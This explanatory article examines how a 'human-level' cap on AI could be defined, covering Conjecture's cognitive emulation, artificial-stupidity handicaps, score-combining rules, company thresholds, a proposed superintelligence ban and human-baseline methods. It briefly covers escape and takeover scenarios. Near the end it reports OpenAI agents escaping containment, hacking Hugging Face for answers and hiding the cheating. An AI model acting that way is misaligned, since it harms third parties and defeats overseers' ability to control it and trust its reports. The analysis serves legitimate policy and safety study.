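# Which humans set the ceiling for an AI system capped at human level

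## What it means to cap an AI system at human level

A capability cap is a limit, by design or by rule, on how well an AI system may perform. Several proposals for safer AI set that limit at human ability, so the system may do what people can do, but only roughly as well as they do it. Supporters of the cap doubt that anyone can control a machine far more capable than its makers, but they still want machines that can do research and paid work.

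People differ greatly in ability, so the phrase "human level" leaves most of the decision about where to set the cap open. A supermarket cashier, a licensed surgeon and John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory and modern computing, are all human, but a machine with the cashier's abilities would be very different from one with von Neumann's. The *reference human* is the person, percentile of a population or group whose performance defines the cap. Engineers can't build to the cap, and inspectors can't check that a system meets it, until someone chooses a reference human.

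### Why hold a machine to human ability

Legislators and managers have spent centuries working out rules for agents who read at a certain speed, forget things, need sleep and cannot copy themselves. Conjecture, a London AI safety company, argued in its proposal *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) that normal laws will not work for advanced AI because nobody can ensure that it will stay within the limits of ability that legislators took for granted. If the AI is kept within those limits, the old rules apply again. People's intuitions also apply, since someone who has supervised staff for twenty years has a fair idea of how a human-like system might go wrong.

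The argument for a cap doesn't require humans to be safe. In a footnote, Conjecture denied that humans are "inherently aligned" and attributed the benefit to familiarity, because people know roughly when human thinking works tolerably and how bad things get when it fails. But people are less familiar with exceptional humans. Courts and employers have dealt with hundreds of millions of ordinary workers but only one von Neumann. The argument is therefore strongest when the reference is a typical person, and it weakens as the reference gets rarer.

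Some early readers rejected the premise because they thought existing institutions restrain even human-level agents badly, citing the race among AI companies as an example. Others replied that food and medicine are much safer than in Victorian times, so people have learned something about governing each other. Both sides have a point, and their disagreement matters when choosing the reference for "human level". Institutions that can handle a dishonest clerk may fail to restrain a rich corporation, and a machine as capable as a corporation would benefit from that failure.

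### Two routes to the cap

One way to build a human-level system is to record what people write or do and train a model to imitate it. Each recorded person is a *demonstrator*. If the model only does what its demonstrators would have done, it should be no more capable than they are. A system limited this way is an *imitation-bounded system*, although researchers dispute whether the limit holds.

The alternative is to assemble the system from parts that engineers understand and that reason as people do. Connor Leahy, co-founder of Conjecture and its chief executive at the time, described this approach in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg. He said Conjecture's systems would be software with neural networks as some of the pieces, rather than big neural networks trained on human data. The systems would give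 the user a trace of the reasoning behind each result, and the user could inspect and question any step. Leahy expected ordinary neural networks to learn leaps of logic that no human could follow.

Imitation limits the system's outputs, while the second approach limits the process that produces them. Both require choosing whose behaviour to record or whose reasoning to rebuild.

### Artificial stupidity

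Before Conjecture tried this, *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposed handicapping an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to handle most intellectual tasks) until it matched a human. The term "artificial stupidity" comes from programmers' habit of making chatbots mistype and video-game enemies miss their first shot so that people would enjoy dealing with them.

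Some of the handicaps Trazzi and Yampolskiy propose concern hardware. They would allow the system no more than 10 gigabytes of storage, because the compressed text of the English Wikipedia took up about 12, and a machine that stored all of it would know more than any person. They would also give it a tiny working memory and a delay that grows with the complexity of each decision. Other handicaps concern software. The system would not be allowed to rewrite its own code, and it should have some human biases, such as the planning fallacy, people's tendency to plan too optimistically, which might cause an attempted takeover to fail.

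Trazzi and Yampolskiy propose that the system be "less capable than an average person", or equally capable. But their formal argument uses a broader standard, counting a problem as one for human-level AI if "the union of all humans" can solve it. To hold a machine to human limits, a designer must specify those limits. Specifying them fully is at least as hard as building human-level AI, because a machine that knew exactly which questions a person could answer, and how, could pass any Turing test (a test in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation). Trazzi and Yampolskiy instead set rough maxima for particular abilities, and they concede that a system under such heavy constraints might not be generally intelligent.

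### Conjecture's cognitive emulation

Conjecture published its proposal on 25 February 2023. It withheld most technical details because, it said, other companies were racing to build the most powerful systems they could. Its stated goal was "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". The company aimed for a system whose abilities engineers could predict and limit, and did not promise that the system would have good values. Its slogan was to build a system that is "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess".

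Conjecture used "emulation" to mean a system that people can trust because they can read it, which does not involve copying a brain. The economist Robin Hanson had used "em" for a simulation of a particular person's brain, which one might trust because one trusts the person, though its inner workings would remain a mystery. In Conjecture's system, a step could run on a neural network or on ordinary code, as long as it did what a human thought would do and nothing unaccounted for happened in the background. The company called computation that works without anyone knowing why "Magic". It thought some Magic would have to stay, but that engineers should use as little as possible and keep track of where it is.

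Readability makes the cap possible. Developers who train ever larger black boxes cannot predict which abilities will appear. Users of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, were still finding new ones long after its release. According to Conjecture, engineers who understood every part of a system could keep it within a "human-like regime" and notice if it was about to leave.

Conjecture also proposed a test, which is that any scheme involving humans should still work without drastic changes when cognitive emulations replace them. A system that fails this test is probably a slightly more elaborate version of the dangerous kind of system.

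Replacing workers with an emulation is a good test, but it leaves open which humans set the ceiling. The emulation has to behave like a porter if it replaces a hospital's night porters, and like a chief chemist if it replaces the chief chemist of a drug company. The ceiling therefore depends on the job, and one system that passed in every job would have a range of skills that no person has ever had.

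Conjecture never said which human it meant. Its text mentions scientists, paid workers and speedrunners (players who compete to finish video games as fast as possible) to show that humans can pursue many kinds of goals. The chess slogan doesn't specify a human either. A weak club player and the world champion both look some moves ahead and rely on trained intuition about which moves are promising, so they are good at chess for much the same reasons, even though the champion would win every game between them.

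### Leahy's answers, and his readers'

Greenberg pressed Leahy on this point four months later. Leahy had summed up the idea as building systems "as smart as humans and no smarter". Greenberg objected that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, was already superhuman at chess, and that ChatGPT had read more than any human ever could. Leahy agreed that his wording was poor and replaced it with "solves problems the way humans solve them". He accepted that such a system would beat people in some respects, for instance because it never sleeps. The new wording is a retreat because it restricts how a system solves problems without limiting how well it performs.

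Later in the same conversation, Leahy did give a level, and it was very high. He said a cognitive emulation could not invent any technology that von Neumann could not have invented. He thought this limit was important because he expected such technologies to exist and to be extremely dangerous. His main evidence that human-style reasoning can achieve a great deal was his own computer, which perhaps hundreds of thousands of people at Apple, its suppliers and elsewhere helped make. He was right that no single step in making it was beyond a human, but no one person, including von Neumann, could have made the whole machine, so limiting each step to human level is a much looser cap than limiting the result.

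The proposal didn't fully define human level, and readers interpreted it differently. One liked the cap because a legislator could state it in a sentence: the AI may not do anything that you couldn't pay an employee to do. Another took it to allow minds two or three standard deviations above the human average. On a bell curve, about one person in 44 is at least two standard deviations above average, and about one in 740 is at least three.

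A deeper objection is that nobody knows where human ability ends. People were bad at arithmetic until they had positional numerals, in which a digit's place determines its value, and then became surprisingly good at it with the same brains. A medieval regulator who capped a machine at the best human arithmetic of the time would have set a limit that schoolchildren now pass. The objection is stronger against Leahy because he holds that a massive amount of human cognition happens outside the head, in tools and institutions, and he pointed out that most people need paper for sums of more than five digits. A cap has to specify a date and a list of permitted tools, or it will rise with every new notation. Even a system within the human range might escape containment, since some people are very persuasive and a system with their skill might talk its guards into letting it out.

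### Fast copies and many copies

Software runs as fast as its hardware allows, and anyone with enough hardware can copy it. Several readers noted that speed and copying could defeat the cap even if every copy obeyed it. A large group of emulations running at high speed would be something like a civilisation with thousands of years to make plans. One critic presented this as a dilemma, in which a single emulation at human speed does nothing that an employer couldn't get by hiring someone, but a thousand of them at a thousand times human speed are a different kind of system.

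The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence, and Trazzi and Yampolskiy adopted his terms in 2018. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, only much faster; a *collective superintelligence* is a large number of lesser minds that together outperform anything that now exists; a *quality superintelligence* is cleverer than a human mind. Trazzi and Yampolskiy's hardware limits deal with speed, and their software limits try to restrict quality. They proposed no limit on the number of minds.

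Leahy asked Greenberg to imagine thousands of copies of a system as smart as von Neumann, each needing no sleep, having no mercy, and reasoning ten times as fast as a person. He thought that a thousand such sociopaths, told to make as much money as possible, would probably be enough to destroy the world, or at least to start a third world war. Greenberg broke the scenario into steps. The thousand could plausibly earn a billion dollars, the billion could pay for 100,000 more copies, and those could build a drone army. Each copy is at the level that Leahy named as the limit on what a cognitive emulation could invent.

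The thousand von Neumanns are agents with a goal of their own, whereas Leahy insisted that a cognitive emulation is not an agent. He described it as a reasoning aid that leaves the goals to its user, which makes the user something like a thousand minds of ordinary strength instead of one mind a thousand times smarter. He also admitted that the bound is easily lost if someone puts the system in a loop that keeps prompting it towards a large goal, as the program AutoGPT did with OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. Under this proposal, people are protected mostly by the system's lack of agency and the user's care, and the human level of each copy adds little.

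### What Conjecture did next

A few months later, Conjecture dealt with part of the problem by ruling out autonomous agents and swarms. Its *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) describes libraries of "human-level AI macros", small programs that each automate a piece of work, with a human in the loop. The larger system should be able to build a module to solve any given human-level task. Conjecture still did not specify which humans set that level.

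The next substantial account, Leahy and Alfour's *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (2024), made cognitive emulation the last of five phases, after developer tools, a new programming language and two kinds of scaling. They reported "a fair amount of work" on it already, but left the questions of what human cognition is and how to achieve it for "another day". Their everyday yardstick was anything you could write on a sheet of paper and hand to your intern. Their milestone for the final phase was much more demanding, since they hoped to distil the proof techniques that research mathematicians pass on mostly by word of mouth. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down, and he moved to ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence.

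### Four candidates

These proposals and the arguments about them use four kinds of reference human. The *typical worker* is Trazzi and Yampolskiy's average person, or Leahy and Alfour's intern. The *credentialed expert* has passed the exams or holds the licence that a profession requires. The *best individual* is someone like von Neumann, or the strongest person in a field today. The *team* is a laboratory, a company or a whole supply chain. Suppose someone asks four systems, one capped at each level, to design a new computer chip. The first could format the documentation and book the meetings. The second could lay out one block of the circuit to someone else's specification. The third might think of a new way to organise a computer, as von Neumann did in 1945, but would still need other people to turn it into a product. The fourth could deliver the finished chip and the factory process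 for making it.

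## Writing down which human, on which tasks, with which tools

To test whether a chip-design system stays within a human-level cap, an inspector needs a statement that a test result could contradict, such as "A single copy of the system, run for eight hours, scores no higher on any of these 200 circuit-layout tasks than the 90th percentile of engineers with five years' experience who had the same amount of time, standard design software and no AI assistant." A cap set at "a credentialed expert" is too vague to test, because engineers with the same licence work at different speeds and with different software, and some are much better than others.

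That sentence specifies the population, the percentile, the tasks, the time, the tools and the number of copies. The words "on any of" also determine how scores on different tasks combine. Changing one of these choices can move the ceiling more than replacing a typical worker with an expert.

### Population and percentile

A cap at the 99th percentile of the world's adults would allow no ability to translate Finnish, because fewer than one adult in a hundred reads it. The usual remedy is to count only people who have the skill. Someone then has to decide who qualifies, and a stricter requirement raises the ceiling. For example, the median person who programs for a living is far more skilled than the median person who has ever written a program.

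If the cap refers to "the best human", it also depends on how many people are compared. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 100 people is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of a million about 4.9. A regulator who writes "the best human" and then tests 100 volunteers has in practice capped the system at the best of those 100. The 90th percentile doesn't rise with the number of people tested, since testing more people only makes the estimate more precise.

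### Tasks

A cap restricts a system only on the tasks someone listed, and splitting those tasks more finely can loosen the cap. Suppose the task is to write a legal brief, and the ceiling is the best brief by any lawyer in the sample. If the regulator splits the work into finding precedents, drafting the argument and checking citations, a different lawyer may be best at each step. A system that matches the best lawyer at each step could then write a better brief than any of them could write alone. Leahy's example of a computer, which no single person could have made, shows the same effect across an industry.

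Most task lists also measure what a system can do now and ignore how fast it learns. A first-year medical student and a retired accountant may get the same mark on a surgery exam today, but only the student is likely to pass it in five years. A system under the cap might be well over it within a day if someone gave it a textbook. The list can cover learning speed by including tasks in which the human and the system get the same unfamiliar material and the same amount of time to study it.

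### Time and tools

Most people do better work in a week than in an hour, so whoever sets the cap has to specify how long the reference human gets, and should also specify whether the system gets the same amount of clock time. A program that works 30 times as fast as a person can fit 240 hours of human work, or thirty working days, into an eight-hour test. If the rule compares their output after eight hours, the program's speed can push it over the cap. Giving the human thirty days, to match the amount of work the program did, sets a higher ceiling.

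The hardest question about tools is whether the reference human may use AI. Many professionals now do, so banning it makes the human less like a real worker. Allowing it makes the cap circular, because a person with an AI assistant can usually do at least as well as the assistant alone, so the ceiling rises with each new model. One solution is to allow only the tools available at a fixed date. OpenAI did this in its 2025 Preparedness Framework, which sets out which abilities call for stronger safeguards. For biological and chemical threats, it compared a model's help with what people could do using the tools available in 2021.

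### Copies and speed

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gives the fullest published set of numbers on copies and speed in its definition of a "superhuman coder", a system the two forecasters expected AI companies to build. The definition compares this system with the best programmer at a leading AI company. Using 5 per cent of its computing budget, the company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers. On average, each agent must finish coding tasks in a thirtieth of the time the top coder needs. The definition measures speed by finished tasks, so an agent doesn't have to think 30 times as fast if it wastes less effort.

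A company with 100 researchers would then have 3,000 agents. If the work could be divided perfectly, they would do as much coding as 90,000 copies of the company's best programmer. Each agent's code might still be no better than that programmer's, which would keep it within a cap on quality.

A cap on total output therefore has to limit the number of copies multiplied by their speed. If it limited only the number of copies, a developer could still raise output by buying faster chips. A limit set as a share of the company's computing budget would be easy to audit, but it would rise whenever the company bought more computers.

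### Three ways to combine scores

Suppose a regulator tests three people on mathematics, negotiation and programming. Ana scores (90, 40, 40), Ben (40, 90, 40) and Chloe (40, 40, 90). Each averages 56.7. The regulator could cap a system at their level in at least three ways.

A *per-task ceiling* caps the system's score on each task at the best human score on that task. If *s(i, k)* is person *i*'s score on task *k* and *x(k)* is the system's, then *x(k)* may not exceed the largest *s(i, k)* for that task. In this example, the ceiling is 90 on every task, so the system may score (90, 90, 90), even though no one person scores 90 on all three.

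A cap on the average requires only that the system's mean score not exceed the best person's mean. It forbids scores of (90, 90, 90) but permits (100, 35, 35), which beats every human at mathematics. A developer could keep a system with superhuman hacking ability under the cap by making it bad at poetry. The result also depends on how the regulator weights the tasks and how much skill a point represents in each one.

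A *single-person ceiling* requires one person *i* to do at least as well as the system on every task, so that *x(k)* ≤ *s(i, k)* for all *k*. It rules out both of those systems. The per-task ceiling allows a different person to match or beat the system on each task.

| System's scores | Per-task ceiling | Cap on the average | Single-person ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| (90, 90, 90) | permits | forbids | forbids |
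| (100, 35, 35) | forbids | permits | forbids |
| (55, 55, 55) | permits | permits | forbids |
| (85, 40, 35) | permits | permits | permits |

The third row shows how strict the single-person ceiling is. A system that scores 55 on everything has a lower average than Ana, Ben or Chloe, and on every task one of them beats it easily. The ceiling still forbids it, because none of the three scores at least 55 on every task. A regulator could test more people to look for a generalist, or could decide that the strictness is worthwhile. For example, someone who wants to make and release a pathogen needs to know virology, get hold of materials and avoid detection, and society is safer because few people can do all of that, a protection that a per-task ceiling would remove.

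Percentiles complicate the single-person ceiling because people have no natural order across several tasks. To rank Ana against Ben, someone must first choose a single measure, such as their average score. The regulator can then find the person at the 90th percentile of that measure and use that person's score on each task as the ceiling.

Taking the 90th percentile separately on each task gives a per-task ceiling that is much higher than it sounds. If skills were unrelated, only one person in ten billion would be in the top tenth on all of ten tasks, and there are fewer than ten billion people. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the real share is larger, but still far less than one in ten.

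### Percentiles and the well-educated adult

Most published definitions that mention humans describe a level for AI to reach. A regulator can't turn such a definition into a cap just by banning systems that meet it. For example, a law against systems that are "at least as good as experts on most tasks" would permit a system that far surpasses every expert on 40 per cent of tasks and fails at the rest.

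The best-known scale comes from *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind. An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of "skilled adults", an "Expert" system the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. "Skilled adults" are those who have the skill in question, so when the task is writing English, only adults who are literate and fluent in English count.

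The percentiles apply to each task separately, so a cap based on them would also be set task by task. A general system at the Expert level would be in the top tenth of skilled people at most mental tasks, which is probably true of no human. Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks to include, what share of them a system must master, a time limit, or a standard set of tools. They did include learning new skills among the tasks for general systems, which many other definitions leave out.

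In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues require the system to match the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult". They took a standard model of human intelligence from psychology and divided it into ten abilities, including mathematics, working memory and speed, each worth 10 per cent of the total.

Each ability is scored separately, so a system could get full marks with a combination of strengths that no adult has, even though "well-educated adult" suggests a single person as the ceiling. The total score would also make a poor cap, because each ability can contribute at most 10 per cent. A system that surpasses every living mathematician gets the same mathematics score as one that matches the well-educated adult. A system with a total of 90 per cent might be slightly below the adult in everything, or far beyond any human in nine abilities and unable to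 form long-term memories. "Well-educated" is also vague, since it could mean a good secondary education or a doctorate.

### Milestones above the best human

Kokotajlo and Lifland's later milestones use rarer people as the reference. The milestone after the superhuman coder is a "superhuman AI researcher", which does the job of the best human AI researcher, again 30 times as fast and with 30 times as many agents. It must also have enough breadth to do the same, on average, for other top researchers "with complementary skills". If one scientist is best at designing experiments and another at making training efficient, the system has to stand in for both. This is a per-task standard within one profession, although "on average" allows some weak spots.

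By the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, had extended this standard beyond AI research. Its "top-human-expert-dominating AI" equals or beats the leading specialists in "virtually all cognitive tasks". A system held exactly at this milestone would match, or nearly match, the best human at each task. The group doesn't say how many exceptions "virtually all" allows.

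Superintelligence comes later still, and the group defines it by a distance. The gap between the system and the best human must be twice the gap between the best human and the median professional. Kokotajlo and Lifland had explained in April 2025, for AI researchers, that they measure such gaps on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of skill counts as one equal step. If the median professional has skill *m*, the best has *b* and the system has *a*, the condition is

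log *a* − log *b* = 2 (log *b* − log *m*), which gives *a* / *b* = (*b* / *m*)².

Under Kokotajlo and Lifland's equation, if the best researcher is 10 times as good as the median one, a superintelligent researcher has to be 100 times as good as the best. They also say the system's lead over the best researcher must be "2 doublings more" than that researcher's lead over the median one. Read literally, that requires the system to be only 40 times as good as the best. The two versions agree only when the best researcher is exactly four times as good as the median, so a rule that adopts this definition should use the equation.

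Multiples like these need a quantity with no maximum, such as the value of a researcher's work. Exam marks are unsuitable because if the best human gets 95 out of 100 and the median professional gets 80, the required score would be above 100. The population used for the median also matters. For AI researchers it is the staff of a single leading company, while for superintelligence it is a whole field, where the median is probably lower and the required gap therefore wider.

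A ban on superintelligence defined this way would not cap AI systems at human level. With the same 10-to-1 ratio, a system 50 times as good as the best human would still be legal.

### The researcher in company safety frameworks

AI companies also compare their models with human researchers because they have promised, in their safety frameworks, to strengthen safeguards once a model reaches certain abilities. Automating AI research is one of the abilities they worry about most, and the thresholds they published in 2025 use three quite different workers as the standard of comparison.

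Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set one threshold at a model that could fully automate the work of an "entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. This is close to a single-person standard, because one employee does the whole job. But entry-level researchers have different specialities, so a model that could replace any of them would know more than each one does. The policy's wording doesn't specify a percentile among these researchers or limit the model's speed or number of copies.

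OpenAI defined its "High" threshold for self-improvement more specifically, as a model whose effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher an assistant who is a "highly performant mid-career research engineer", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. This definition specifies the year and, in effect, the number of copies, which is one per researcher. Because it measures the assistant's effect on other people's work, a model with uneven strengths could qualify without matching any actual engineer on every task. One of the two tests for the higher "Critical" threshold is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", but OpenAI doesn't say which scientists it must beat.

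Under Google DeepMind's threshold for automation, a model must be able to fully automate the work of "any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI" at about the same cost. Because the model must be able to replace every such team, this is a per-task standard with teams in place of individuals. The other two standards lack a cost condition, which is a useful addition. The condition doesn't limit speed, so a model that did a year's work in a week for a year's wages would meet it.

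All three are meant to warn companies when a model becomes good enough, so some vagueness is acceptable if the companies err on the early side. For someone enforcing a cap, the same vagueness is a loophole. In weapons thresholds, the human is often the model's user. OpenAI asks whether a model gives a "novice" real help in making a known biological or chemical threat. Such a rule limits what a person can do with the system, and it could forbid a model with the knowledge of an ordinary virologist.

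### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Legislators have been less specific than the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress on 23 September 2026, but it has not become law. Their summary of the plan from three weeks earlier, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed outlawing systems with capabilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks. That wording would outlaw even a system that only reached human level.

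The bill they introduced is narrower. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that it prohibits a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) likewise describes a system that "exceeds" human ability. Because it drops the word "match," this part of the bill would allow a system exactly at human level.

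Another Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, still has the broader verb. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* says the bill would have a federal programme assess systems that can "match or exceed human cognition across most domains". A broad definition does less damage there because it leads to an assessment rather than a prison sentence.

Neither comparison specifies which human is the standard. If it is the average adult, a court might find that existing models beat that standard at most written tasks. If it is the best human at each task, a system could match the record-holders in every field and remain legal.

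"Most" combines scores in a fourth way, by counting the tasks on which the system wins. Against Ana, Ben and Chloe, a system scoring (100, 35, 35) would stay within the cap because it beats everyone on only one of the three tasks. A system scoring (100, 100, 0) would exceed it because it beats everyone on two. The count also depends on who draws up the list, and "domains or tasks" allows either a list of domains or a list of tasks. A system that excelled at every kind of programming would win in one domain but perhaps in hundreds of tasks.

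The September summary also covered systems that "can easily be modified" to reach the forbidden level. This clause matters for designing a cap because it would cover a powerful model that a developer holds at human level with a setting. Trazzi and Yampolskiy's handicapped machine might be forbidden too if its owner could restore the missing memory in an afternoon.

The bill's second definition of superintelligence, which needs no reference human, covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Stan reports that the temporary pause on advanced AI would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations, a threshold that an auditor can check without testing people.

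### The precursor traits

The bill's broadest provision is its list of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development, and another concerns bypassing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

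In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen objects that this would outlaw AI that companies already use. Reason is a libertarian magazine that tends to oppose new federal departments, but Schlangen's best evidence comes from the bill's sponsors. When they announced the bill, they attributed two of the listed traits to today's models, saying that these "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI".

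METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, supplied more evidence in November, when it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the use of AI in research explained most of the acceleration. Lawyers could argue over whether a doubling "greatly" accelerates research, but Schlangen points out that "automate" has no such qualifier.

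Sanders's announcement also cited an incident that appears to show both hacking and deception. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment, and tried to hide the cheating. So the objection is probably right about what the bill covers, but supporters who consider today's models dangerous may see that as the bill's purpose rather than a flaw.

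Even people who want strict rules disagree about this. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023, saw arguments for a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years. But as soon as the sponsors announced their plan, he wrote in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that the plan "clearly goes too far".

The traits pose a separate problem for a human-level cap because ordinary people have several of them. Children deceive adults, a competent chemist can help design a chemical weapon, and AI researchers are paid to speed up AI research. A system held strictly to the level of one mid-career research engineer could therefore break the law, even though it would pass the bill's own comparison with human performance.

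Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. According to Reason, the present bill uses that term once and never defines it. A narrower law would depend almost entirely on the definition, and its drafters would have to say whether the ban covers a single artificial research engineer or applies only once there are many copies, perhaps a thousand.

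## Measuring a system against typical workers and credentialed experts

If a law capped AI at the level of one research engineer, inspectors would have to give their test to some research engineers to learn how well such engineers do on it. A *human baseline* is the set of results that a described group of people gets on the same test an AI system takes. Good baselines are slow and expensive to make, and many published ones leave out facts that an inspector would need.

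### How evaluators make a baseline

Evaluators first have to decide which humans to compare a system with. METR pays people to complete its tasks so that it can measure how long each task takes a human. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people are skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years' relevant experience on average, and most went to one of the world's top 100 universities. An inspector can use a description like this, which also makes clear that METR's "human expert" is not an average programmer.

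Few evaluators can recruit at random from a whole profession, so they ask colleagues, advertise to freelancers or write to university departments. The people who reply differ from those who don't. For example, a surgeon with a full operating list is unlikely to spend a day on an evaluator's test.

Pay affects how hard recruits try. Someone on a flat fee earns the same for giving up after two hours as for working for eight, and giving up out of impatience then counts as lack of skill in the baseline. METR's data on how often people succeed has this problem. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* reports that METR has downplayed those figures because its participants had little incentive to finish long tasks.

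It is hard to give people and AI systems equal time and tools. METR generally gives people the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and asks them to work as fast as they can. Both start with no knowledge of the project. This is fair to the AI but unlike most jobs, where people already know the code and their colleagues. METR compares its recruits to new hires or freelancers, and thinks they probably take longer than an expert would in everyday work. A system that matches them is therefore about as good as a competent engineer on the first day of a job.

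Finally, METR combines the attempts into one number, the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person finishes in two hours and another in eight, the geometric mean is the square root of 2 × 8, or four hours, while the ordinary average is five. METR would leave out a third person who gave up after ten hours. Excluding failures makes sense for estimating how long a task takes someone who can do it, but a cap based only on people who succeeded would be above the typical recruit's level.

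In the position paper *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), Kevin Wei and colleagues checked 115 published human baselines against a list of good practices. They concluded that existing methods are too loose and too poorly documented to support firm claims that a model is "superhuman". Common faults include small samples of people who were easy to recruit, different questions or instructions for people and models, and missing margins of error.

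Documentation of human baselines is still poor. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on tests for models that interpret images. Only 49 had any human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, has a list that an inspector could adopt almost unchanged. It asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the AI's.

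Errors in a human baseline can make the cap too low or too high. Bored or underpaid participants make human performance look worse than it is. That helps a company advertise its product as superhuman, but an inspector who used the same data would set the cap too low and forbid some systems that are within the human range. Overestimating people is more dangerous, because it makes the cap too high and allows systems that should have failed.

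### Credentials and skill

A licence or degree shows that its holder once scored above a pass mark, but gives little indication of how far above. For AI research, the best evidence on how much experts differ comes from METR's *RE-Bench* (Wijk and colleagues, 2024), a set of seven machine-learning engineering problems, such as making code run faster on a graphics chip. METR recruited 61 experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts in total. Scores are scaled so that the starting code gets 0 and a strong solution prepared in advance gets 1.

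In about 18 per cent of the attempts, an expert worked for a day without improving on the starting code and scored zero. Another 24 per cent matched or beat the strong solution. If a regulator capped a system at "a machine-learning expert", the cap could refer to either level of performance.

Some of that spread is luck. The 71 attempts came from 61 people, at least 51 of whom tried only once, so METR couldn't always tell a weak engineer from a good one who had a bad day or drew an unfamiliar problem. Lasting skill therefore varies less than the raw scores suggest, but it would have to vary far less still for "expert" to mean a single level of skill.

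In the same study, the ceiling depended heavily on the time allowed. The best AI agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. At eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. A regulator would therefore have judged the same agents far above the cap in a two-hour test and well below it in a 32-hour test.

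### Generalists and specialists in medicine

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests before naming a disease. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the physicians, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80 per cent of the time and the physicians 47 per cent, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

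Reference materials probably helped the physicians a good deal. In 2025, in Microsoft's first version of the comparison, 21 physicians had to work without any and got 20 per cent right. The two groups may also have differed in other ways.

Using specialists could have raised or lowered the human score, depending on how Microsoft assigned the cases. As an invented example, suppose the hard cases fall evenly into ten specialties, and a specialist correctly diagnoses 80 per cent of cases in their own field and 20 per cent of the rest. One specialist working through the whole set would get 26 per cent, which is worse than the real generalists did. Ten specialists who each saw only the cases in their own field would get 80 per cent, about the same as the machine. But someone would already have had to send each patient to the right department, which is a large part of the diagnosis.

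A generalist is thus a fair choice for a cap meant to hold a system to what one doctor can do across medicine, and MAI-DxO far exceeds that cap. If the cap refers to the best available doctor for each case, we can't tell from the study whether the system exceeds it.

### Coding tasks in late 2026

METR measures ability by the length of the tasks a system can complete. It first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to an AI agent's successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a human *t* hours is

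*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*),

where *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer and *h* is the agent's *50% time horizon*, the length at which it succeeds half the time. If *β* is 1, the agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time only on tasks a quarter as long as *h*.

The tests began to run out of hard tasks in 2026. METR (2026) estimated that only 31 of the 228 tasks in its January suite would take a person eight hours or more. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. With so few hard tasks, small choices in the analysis mattered more, and when METR fixed one modelling mistake, the time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 per cent.

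METR therefore added longer and more open-ended tasks for its November update. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the time horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. They found horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

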